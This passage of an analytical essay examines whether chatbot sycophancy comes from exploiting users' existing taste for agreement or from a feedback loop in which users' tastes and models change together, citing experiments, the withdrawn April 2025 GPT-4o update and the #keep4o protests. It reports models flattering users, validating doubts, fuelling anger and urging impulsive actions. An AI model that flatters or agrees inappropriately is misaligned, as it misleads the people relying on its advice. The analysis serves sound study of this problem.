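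The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, and under heavy optimisation it learned to end conversations with repeated affectionate goodbyes. This is good evidence that live feedback can move a model towards what its users reward. The study did not measure sycophancy, though, and a cheerful chatbot can still correct people. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it rolled back for sycophancy, is more relevant, but a single incident can't show how much sycophancy live feedback normally adds.

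Human feedback doesn't always make models more sycophantic. Yao and colleagues recount that in 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pre-trained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this agreement. The chatbot that Shapira and colleagues tested did become more sycophantic. The results may differ because the raters, the starting models or the strength of optimisation differed, but there are too few public comparisons to tell.

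A second reply to the stage-by-stage studies is that fine-tuning data may contain habits from earlier preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizeable portion of the fine-tuning data in the recipes they studied. Those models had already undergone preference training. If raters' liking for agreement made a frontier model sycophantic, and a smaller model learned from its answers, the smaller model's sycophancy would appear in tests to originate in fine-tuning, even though it began with raters.

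Even base models may carry this influence. The developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier finished models to filter its pre-training data and to write some of it. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, only the Qwen base model lacked the usual large gap from its finished version. That fits the idea that it inherited the influence from those earlier models, though a single exception could have other causes.

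There is no good estimate of how much sycophancy models inherit in this way. The experiments with teacher models make this inheritance plausible, since a teacher's sycophancy can pass through data that looks neutral. They also suggest a limit, because plain imitation passed on much less sycophancy than contrastive training did. In a preliminary check by Yang and colleagues, a Stanford dataset of human preferences activated the sycophancy direction less than either the fine-tuning or the preference data. That result fits inheritance if model-written text is more sycophantic than human text, but the datasets also differ in subject and style.

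### How much is left to explain?

Preference training usually accounts for a small part of the open models' average sycophancy score, and human taste may account for little of that part. Either explanation would therefore leave most of these models' sycophancy unexplained if it were applied only to the preference stage.

The share could be much larger in commercial chatbots that learn from live feedback, or if fine-tuning data contains a lot of inherited sycophancy. Outsiders can't measure it in these chatbots because the companies don't publish their training recipes or a checkpoint from each stage. The evidence supports the claim that a preference for agreement sometimes makes models more sycophantic, but not that it is generally the main cause.

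If only a small share of the flattery came from raters' tastes, that would be a bigger problem for the runaway explanation than for exploitation. Exploitation could still account for that share, but the runaway explanation requires it to be large, because only flattery that responds to people's tastes can grow when those tastes grow.

The worked example shows the difference. There, the model started with 1.5 units of flattery, all of which followed from people's taste. With an exposure effect of 0.4, flattery rose without limit. Suppose instead that 1 unit comes from other sources and stays fixed, and only the remaining 0.5 follows taste:

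> flattery = 1 + 0.5 × taste

People first see the same 1.5 units of flattery, which still makes them want more. But each extra unit of taste now adds only half a unit of flattery, so the loop weakens with each turn. Taste settles at 1.5 and flattery at 1.75. In this example, no exposure effect, however strong, can produce a runaway as long as an extra unit of taste adds no more than one unit of flattery.

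Inherited sycophancy complicates this result. If developers keep writing fine-tuning data with the latest preference-trained models, the unit assumed to be fixed also follows people's tastes, one model generation behind, and should count towards the loop.

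## Does using a flattering model change what people want?

Only the coevolution explanation requires that using an agreeable model changes people's taste for agreement. A direct test would measure that taste before and after several weeks of use. The closest experiments last three or four weeks, but most of them measure whether people would rather talk to a chatbot or to another person. They give fairly good evidence that using chatbots can change people's preferences, but much weaker evidence that it changes their taste for agreement.

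### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues ran three shorter studies before a three-week experiment in which chatbots differed in how much they agreed with people. In one, 228 people described a personal situation and rated what they would want from a conversation about it, either with someone close to them or with a chatbot. They wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from a person (d = 0.77 and 0.64), but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the next, the 391-person study, a sycophantic chatbot made people feel more supported than a neutral one did. Its advantage was in understanding and recognition of strengths (d = 0.54 and 0.73), the two things people had wanted more from a person, and there was no detectable difference for practical advice.

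In the last of the three, 592 people discussed a situation with one of these chatbots and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

In the three-week experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 participants in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week they rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from people close to them.

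The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for 59% of it, but greater certainty did not explain it. The 0.37 points is a difference between groups, not a change in the same people over time. The first survey asked about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the participant's own chatbot, so their answers are not directly comparable.

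Participants' ratings of how understood they felt did rise over time with both the neutral and the sycophantic chatbot, but they started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic one. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so they weren't accumulating information about participants. Perhaps participants came to value agreement more, or just got better at explaining themselves to a chatbot.

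Participants in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend detectably less time with other people or feel detectably less understood by them. But they felt more understood by people than by the chatbot by only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

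This result most resembles an exposure effect because it suggests that participants had started to judge ordinary conversation by a higher standard. If they judged chatbots by the same standard, a candid one might seem colder than it used to. But the effect is small, the analysis was exploratory, and nobody tested how these participants would respond to a candid chatbot.

### Choosing a chatbot over a person

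A five-minute conversation can affect whether people choose to talk to a chatbot or a human next time. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference was in the same direction among people who had originally wanted a human.

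Most of the difference between these figures comes from the people who talked to a human, so the pull towards AI is weaker than it seems. The participant counts for the two experiments imply that about 68% of the chatbot group had initially wanted a chatbot, so their preference barely rose. In the human group, the share who wanted a chatbot fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The two questions differ slightly, since one was about the experience just recalled and the other about a future one. Still, talking to a stranger seems to have shifted preferences towards humans more than talking to a chatbot shifted them towards chatbots.

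The same paper includes a longer experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this experiment, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to discuss personal issues with, and they could pick both a chatbot and a human.

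| Conversation topic | Chose AI, start | Chose AI, end | Chose a human, start | Chose a human, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The preference for AI rose when conversations were personal or could become personal, and stayed about the same when they were not. Fang and colleagues caution that every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused some of the changes over the month. These are unlikely to explain the shift towards AI, because the non-personal group took part under the same conditions and its preference didn't rise.

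Agreement may have contributed to the shift. Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after Shi and colleagues adjusted for their original choice and assigned topic. Each one-standard-deviation increase in validation was associated with roughly double the odds of choosing AI. But how often participants shared their problems predicted the choice almost as well, and a chatbot has more feelings to validate when someone confides in it. The researchers didn't assign people to more or less validation, so they can't separate its effect from that of confiding. Validating someone's feelings also isn't necessarily sycophantic.

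The open-ended group's results are also hard to explain by validation. Only 9.6% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet its preference for AI rose almost as much.

The experiment may also have missed resistance, because it enrolled 2,539 people but the analysis covers only the 981 who completed enough of the tasks and surveys. Anyone who stopped using ChatGPT because they found it irritating would have been left out. Ibrahim and colleagues had less of this problem, since 84.3% of their participants with a chatbot completed every session and dropout rates did not differ detectably between groups.

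### A new taste or a better supplier?

People may turn to a chatbot more because they have learned what it offers, even if what they want hasn't changed. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants rated AI's ability to give emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale after five minutes with a chatbot. Those who had wanted a human now rated it about as highly as those who had wanted a chatbot did before the conversation. They had changed their minds about AI, but not necessarily about the kind of support they wanted.

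This is a problem for interpreting the 0.37-point difference as an exposure effect, because exploitation predicts such a difference too. If people already like to feel understood, users of the sycophantic chatbot will quickly notice that it provides this and will be more inclined to return than users of the neutral one. The difference should then last as long as the chatbots stay the same, which is what happened.

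People may also prefer chatbots to humans for reasons unrelated to agreement. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who chose a chatbot expected it to be more confidential and much less judgmental than a human stranger. A user could confide in a chatbot instead of her friends because she can reach it at three in the morning, and still pick the bluntest one available. Her taste for agreement could also grow while she talks to her friends as often as before. Whether people prefer AI to other people is therefore a poor measure of whether they prefer agreement to candour.

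Ibrahim and colleagues used a more suitable measure when they had 500 people choose among three chatbots, but none of those people had taken part in the three-week experiment. If the three-week participants had also chosen among the chatbots at the end, and a larger share of the sycophantic group than of the neutral group had picked the sycophantic one, that would have been much better evidence of an exposure effect.

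A taste acquired from one chatbot would also have to carry over to another for the next model to benefit. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, found some carry-over in a study of 110 people who already used AI companions and who talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their perceptions of it were converging on how they saw their own companions. The study measured perceptions such as how much agency people thought the chatbot had, so it doesn't show whether a liking for agreement would carry over.

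### Do people get tired of it?

If using a chatbot made people want more of what it provides, we might expect them to keep using it after an experiment ends. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked some people to talk to the chatbot Replika for ten minutes a day for three weeks, and others to play word games such as Wordle. Four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued after the study, compared with 62% of the word-game group. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 6 were still using the chatbot and 26 were still playing the games.

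Companion chatbots therefore don't seem unusually habit-forming for the average person. But someone could stop using Replika and still prefer agreement from the next chatbot she tries. Wordle is also a demanding comparison, since it offers a new puzzle every day and was already popular.

An older experiment by Croes and Antheunis (2021), which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, found that people can come to like a chatbot less as they use it. Its 118 participants had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. They became less socially attracted to it and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku was much less capable than current chatbots, so they may have got bored with its limitations.

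The best evidence on habituation comes from a much larger experiment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talk briefly with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in getting to know the user. The coldest was formal and avoided forming a relationship with the user.

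After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people finding the warm versions less engaging, and half from people finding the cold ones more engaging. Ratings of how helpful the chatbots were barely differed between warm and cold versions throughout the month.

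People's wish for AI company changed in the opposite direction. At the end of the month, users of the warm versions reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship than users of the cold versions, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. In a parallel trial, a single conversation produced no detectable difference a month later. Participants also became sadder over the weeks when conversations ended, especially with the warm versions, though most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

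Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking and wanting, in which people seek something more even as they enjoy it less. This makes it hard to tell from a single question whether exposure strengthens or weakens a preference. The researchers would have found resistance if they had asked only about enjoyment, and the first half of a feedback loop if they had asked only about future companionship.

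It also matters which of these reactions affects the data used to train the next model. Habituation would weaken the reward for warmth if users rate each response by how much they enjoyed it, but the growing desire for companionship might strengthen that reward if developers rely on how often people return.

Falling enjoyment is also ambiguous because users who get used to praise could come to prefer plainer responses, or they could need stronger praise to enjoy it as much as before, as in chase-away selection.

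The experiment by Kirk and colleagues gives some evidence against the idea that people need more warmth as they get used to it. Participants preferred the moderately warm version to the warmest one, and the researchers report that excessive warmth backfired, especially over longer periods. But each participant used only one version, so nobody who had got used to moderate warmth had the chance to choose a warmer one.

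Warmth is also different from agreement, since an affectionate friend can still tell you that you are wrong. The two experiments had few measures in common, but they got different results on how understood participants felt. Kirk and colleagues found that participants felt less understood by their chatbots over the weeks, and that the decline was steeper with the warm versions. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants felt more understood, especially by the sycophantic chatbot. The appeal of agreement may fade more slowly than that of displays of personality, but the difference could also come from the experiments' different models, topics and questions.

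The average effect of exposure may hide opposite changes in different people. When Kirk and colleagues followed individuals, 45% came to like and want their chatbot more, while 18% came to like and want it less. Another 23% wanted it more but liked it less, and the remaining 14% liked it more without wanting it more.

### Irritation and distrust

Some users dislike flattery once they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users complained about responses that opened with praise for their question. One tested ChatGPT by proposing weak startup ideas, and it supported all of them. Others compared its answers with those of other chatbots, pretended to be someone else, or wrote instructions to make it more critical.

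People who go to this trouble presumably want candour. But Noshin and colleagues also found users who deliberately sought affirmation, often because they were isolated or dealing with trauma. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample can't show how common either attitude is. Some users may also have disliked flattery all along. Better evidence of resistance comes from users who said they lost trust after noticing that ChatGPT contradicted itself to agree with them.

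*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users may at first accept praise without much thought, then examine it more carefully when it conflicts with their own experience. It also suggests that repeated praise can make people overconfident and less open to contrary information. Under this theory, using a flattering model could lead people either to resist flattery or to want more agreement.

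Users' reactions to flattery seem to depend on how obvious it is. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found in an experiment that when a chatbot's tone was neutral, adapting its opinion to the user's made it seem more authentic and increased trust. When the chatbot also kept complimenting the user, adapting its opinion made it seem less authentic and reduced trust. Users could therefore learn to distrust compliments while still enjoying agreement in a neutral tone.

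Telling people about sycophancy can reduce its appeal faster than experience does. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people. Labeling the chatbot only as an AI had no detectable effect. Labels that explained sycophancy offset people's extra trust in the chatbot and their greater willingness to return to it, but did not make them less susceptible to its influence.

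This result separates two ways a chatbot might affect later ratings. A warned user may come to like agreement less but still believe the chatbot when it says she was right, so self-agreement could still bias her ratings.

There may also be a limit to how much agreement people want in the first place. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model, and 198 others used these versions for feedback on emails. Participants found the version told to prioritise accuracy less respectful and less satisfying than the default. But they did not rate the two versions told to be more sycophantic detectably higher than the default, even though the more extreme one was far less accurate under pressure (8.7% compared with 59.6% on one benchmark).

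With only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed small differences. If there is a limit, either explanation could account for it. People may always have wanted about as much agreement as the default model provides, or they may have come to want that much from using default models. Each person used a single version in one sitting, so the studies can't show whether the limit had moved.

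### Does an early shift that levels off rule out runaway?

Several of these effects appeared early and then stopped growing. The sycophantic and neutral groups differed in advice-seeking early on, and the difference persisted. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, users of the warm versions saw their chatbot as more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and this perception settled after a week. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether their effects would grow or plateau over months or years.

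The early shift in participants' tastes, followed by a plateau, is weak evidence for bounded coevolution over runaway. Each chatbot stayed the same throughout the experiment, so its flattery could not change in response to participants' tastes. Under those conditions, tastes should level off even if tastes and flattery would run away when each could respond to the other.

The worked example makes this clear. If the model's flattery stays fixed, the equation for taste gives

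> resting taste = baseline + [b / (b + c)] × (flattery − baseline)

Here b is the exposure effect and c is the pull back towards the baseline. As before, let the baseline be 1, flattery 1.5 and the pull back 0.2. Taste settles at 1.25 with an exposure effect of 0.2, and at about 1.38 with an effect of 0.6. But if the developer keeps retraining the model on people's tastes, the smaller effect leads to a stable outcome and the larger one to runaway.

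The larger effect levels off sooner, so a quick plateau does not mean that the loop is weak. Taste moves 90% of the way to its resting point in about 2.9 units of time when b is 0.6, compared with 5.8 when b is 0.2.

How far people's taste for flattery moves before it stops is more informative. In the worked example, runaway requires taste to move more than 1/k of the way from its baseline to the model's level of flattery, where k is how much flattery training adds for each extra unit of taste. If k is 1.5, the threshold is two thirds. An exposure effect of 0.2 moves taste half of the way, which is below the threshold, and an effect of 0.6 moves it three quarters of the way, which is above it.

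None of these experiments can be placed on that scale, because none measured both how much flattery a chatbot supplied and how much its users wanted. An effect of d = 0.19 is small compared with the differences between people, but that doesn't show what fraction of the distance users' tastes had moved. An early plateau fits bounded coevolution and the first stage of a runaway about equally well. It also fits exploitation if participants were only learning what their chatbot was like.

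## Do changed tastes reach the next model?

Even if months of flattery make people want more of it, the next model will be no more flattering unless their reactions affect how developers train it or which version they release. In the worked example, a runaway with an overshoot of 1.5 required more than two thirds of the ratings to reflect changed tastes. Developers don't publish that share, but they have confirmed that users' reactions affect their models in several ways.

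### From users to training

User feedback is the most direct route for changed tastes to reach the next model. OpenAI trains its models partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update it withdrew in April 2025. Other reward signals cover whether a response is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

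Users also affect which models OpenAI releases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. This test doesn't change the model's responses, but a company that releases only the candidates its users like still selects for their taste, much as best-of-N sampling does with single responses.

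A third confirmed route affects which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sends each message to either a fast model or one that reasons for longer. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include when users switch models and which responses they prefer. Users' tastes can therefore change ChatGPT's responses even between releases.

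Changed tastes could reach the next model through public ranking sites, though OpenAI's accounts of the April update don't mention them. A developer could train on votes from Chatbot Arena or release whichever version ranks highest there. Either choice would matter because the site's voters leaned towards agreement even with invalid moral claims, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. People who visit a site to compare chatbots have presumably used a lot of them, so their votes should reflect any exposure effect.

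Developers also reuse model output. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on example responses written by people or by existing models, and examples from a sycophantic model can pass on its sycophancy. Users can influence which output gets reused without rating anything for a developer. Wei and colleagues point out that people select, edit and repost what models produce, and that later training data can include whatever they keep. If people mostly share conversations in which a chatbot praised their ideas, a later model could learn from a sample skewed toward praise.

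AI judges that follow written rules weaken the link between users' tastes and the next model. To improve Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic searched roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 for people seeking personal guidance. Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* describes how Anthropic looked for the kinds of pushback that led to sycophantic responses, such as a flood of one-sided detail, and built artificial scenarios around them. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's description of ideal behaviour. Users supplied the situations, but their approval did not affect the grades, so this part of the training would not have reflected a growing taste for flattery.

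Users' tastes still have some influence, because people write the rules and can revise them when users complain. The judge model may also be biased toward agreement by its own preference training. Rules can reward agreement too, as the social harmony rubric did, but the bias in a fixed rubric doesn't grow when users come to like agreement more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, it typically tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

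Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and said this feedback had probably amplified the shift.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the candidate model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the model.

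The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

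### Exploitation, resistance or both?

The speed of the episode favours exploitation. Test users liked the new model before its general release, so it must have appealed to a taste they already had. OpenAI's explanation also doesn't depend on a change in that taste. The company gave users' ratings more influence and weakened the signal that had opposed flattery, and the model became more sycophantic within a single update. In the worked example, the overshoot, k, would rise while people's taste stayed the same.

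But people may have acquired this taste from earlier chatbots. ChatGPT was almost two and a half years old at the time of the update, and earlier versions could have changed the tastes that the thumbs ratings recorded. The timing shows only that the April model did not create the preference it exploited.

This case also gives some support to the negative version of the coevolution explanation, in which people become less responsive to flattery. OpenAI withdrew the model after feedback from a much larger group of users, so their reactions limited the model's flattery, as resistance would. But two days is little time for such a change, and many of those who complained may have disliked flattery all along.

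Flattery can get high ratings and still draw public complaints without any change in users' tastes. Suppose 90 users in 100 slightly prefer a flattering response to a plain one, while the other 10 find it unbearable. Most ratings will favour flattery, but most public complaints will come from the 10. A developer who trains on the ratings and then reverses course because of the complaints is responding to different people each time.

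Complaints can still stop a runaway, whatever causes them. But they work best when a change is sudden enough for users to notice the difference from last week's version. If flattery had risen by the same amount over five updates, each step might have been too small for many people to object to.

After the episode, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, because it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This could either strengthen or weaken the effect of changed tastes on the next model. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one response, whereas satisfaction measured after six months reflects tastes that have had six months to change. The long-term measure will favour less flattery if people tire of it and more if they come to depend on it.

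OpenAI also wrote that AI and society had "co-evolved", but it meant that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. That change in use could raise the average reward for agreement even if nobody's taste had changed.

### The protests over GPT-4o

A few months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many objected under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option for paying users. It announced a final withdrawal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February, which set off a larger wave of protest.

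*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users mourned it as a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* similarly reports that for some people the loss was mainly professional, such as a broken workflow.

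Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026 and used a language model to sort the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. The table covers the 22,879 posts that gave a reason. A post could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and quality of responses | 30.6% |
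| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |

These posts could reflect a changed taste for agreement or an attachment to GPT-4o itself. People who had come to want more agreement should be content with any new model that agreed as much as GPT-4o did, while those attached to GPT-4o might reject even a perfect imitation, as people do with a replacement for a lost pet.

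Much of what users wrote sounds like attachment. One user, who had named their chatbot Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o it was no longer Rui. Another compared using the new model to meeting a new person. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) likewise suggests reading the protest as grief driven by attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable.

Losing the choice also seems to have mattered. Among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such words, so the estimate is rough. The #keep4o movement also complained of broken promises and too little notice in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). People could have made these complaints about losing any product they relied on, whether it was candid or flattering.

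Changed tastes could still be part of the explanation. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o on OpenAI's measures, and some of the people who found it cold may have missed being agreed with. Neither Lai nor Wu had a category for agreement, so we can't tell from their figures how many people missed it. No one measured these users' tastes before they started using GPT-4o, and some may have chosen it because they already liked its manner.

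The posts also come from a small and very committed group. Lai's came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day when it announced the withdrawal, though that could still be several hundred thousand people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model.

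Whatever their motives, the protesters influenced later models. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users said it felt too formal. In the announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI later wrote that feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

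This is good evidence for the second half of the feedback loop, because the wishes of one model's long-time users reached its successors. Those users had influence far out of proportion to their numbers, so even a few people whose tastes change could matter if they complain the loudest. But they asked for warmth, and OpenAI reported adding it without adding sycophancy. Warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

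### Have newer models become more sycophantic?

An unchecked runaway should make each generation of models more sycophantic than the last on the same test. Developers' own figures mostly show the opposite. On OpenAI's fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

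Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 in automated tests of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. In 2026 it found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

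These figures reflect the developers' efforts more than users' tastes. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, and Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on the relationship scenarios described above. Training against a behaviour should reduce it, at least in tests that resemble the training. Each company also compares its new model only with its own recent ones, often on a new test, so the results don't form one long series.

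Independent researchers have run the same tests on several generations of models. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave 350 prompts to each of eight versions of Google's Gemini from three generations and had an AI judge score sycophancy from 1 to 5. Without special instructions, the average rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. It then fell again, and across all the instructions tested, the best Gemini 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. That Gemini 3.0 model was also the judge, which could have biased the comparison, although it graded its own generation slightly more harshly than the others.

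The rise between the first two generations, seen alone, might look like the start of a runaway. The later fall doesn't show whether it was one, since Google may have corrected the problem. Such corrections can be easy. When Keough added a short instruction to put truth above agreement, the average score across all models fell from 2.21 to 1.16, a bigger change than the rise between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5.

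*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* makes the widest comparison, covering 54 models from eight companies in addition to the two in its main experiment. Each model received the same 60 opening messages, in which a user faced a decision and was leaning one way. The researchers counted how many of the considerations in each reply supported that leaning. Every model offered more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and the first few models released were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. The upward trend since 2024 is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136).

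This is evidence against a fast, unchecked runaway in publicly available models, but weaker evidence against a slow one, or one that affects personal conversations more than decisions about investments or public goods. Harder optimisation, rather than runaway, could have caused the early rise.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that the rate of inappropriate agreement without any personal information ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. If the public's taste were the main influence on sycophancy, companies that serve similar users at around the same time should have produced more similar models. The sample mixes large and small models of different ages, but such a wide range suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal.

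Those choices can hide a change in taste completely. Suppose the developer in the worked example holds flattery at 1.5, whatever users want. An exposure effect of 0.6 and a pull back of 0.2 would cause a runaway if the developer kept retraining on users' tastes, but with flattery fixed, taste moves three quarters of the way from 1 to 1.5 and settles at about 1.38. Training on that taste without a countermeasure would produce about 2.06 units of flattery, so the developer has to suppress about 0.56 units to stay at 1.5. Under exploitation, taste stays at 1 and training produces 1.5 units, so the developer has nothing to suppress.

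Anyone testing the model would measure 1.5 in both cases. The developer's extra effort also stops growing once taste settles, so even the developer might not realise the countermeasure was preventing a runaway. A flat or falling score could therefore result from exploitation, bounded coevolution or a suppressed runaway.

### Memory and personalisation

Users' tastes can affect a chatbot much faster through memory than through retraining. Many assistants store facts about a user or add earlier conversations to the prompt, so what someone says today can change a response tomorrow. Contractors' ratings don't dilute a user's influence on this memory, so the feedback loop could in principle run away in one person's conversations even if the slower loop through training did not.

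At Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested part of this loop. They used 3,298 messages, each designed for a particular fictional user and written to tempt a model into agreeing with a claim. They compared 14 models' responses with and without background about that user. The table shows how each kind of background changed the rate of inappropriate agreement. The long conversations contained about 32,000 tokens, or pieces of words.

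| Background before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation including personal material, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different person had little effect, so the presence of a profile alone does not explain the increase. But long personal conversations increased agreement even when they came from someone else, which suggests that a personal tone itself increases agreement.

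The profile mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the question. Inappropriate agreement was also lower with a profile plus personal conversation than with the profile alone. This is some evidence that agreement need not keep rising as an assistant collects more information about someone, although a real memory system might place the most relevant facts next to the question.

The experiment covers only how a user's background affects the model's response. The users were fictional and the researchers had written every conversation in advance, so nobody's taste could change. The profiles also described the user without specifying how much agreement the user wanted. A model might use a profile to predict what someone would like to hear and respond accordingly, which is exploitation aimed at one person. Long-term users could then get more flattery than new ones because the chatbot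 has more information about them, even if their taste for it hasn't grown.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. OpenAI said after the April 2025 episode that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase. Users can also push the fast loop in the other direction. Someone tired of compliments can tell ChatGPT to be more critical, and if it follows the instruction, their resistance takes effect in the next response rather than in the next model.

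## Which studies would separate the two explanations?

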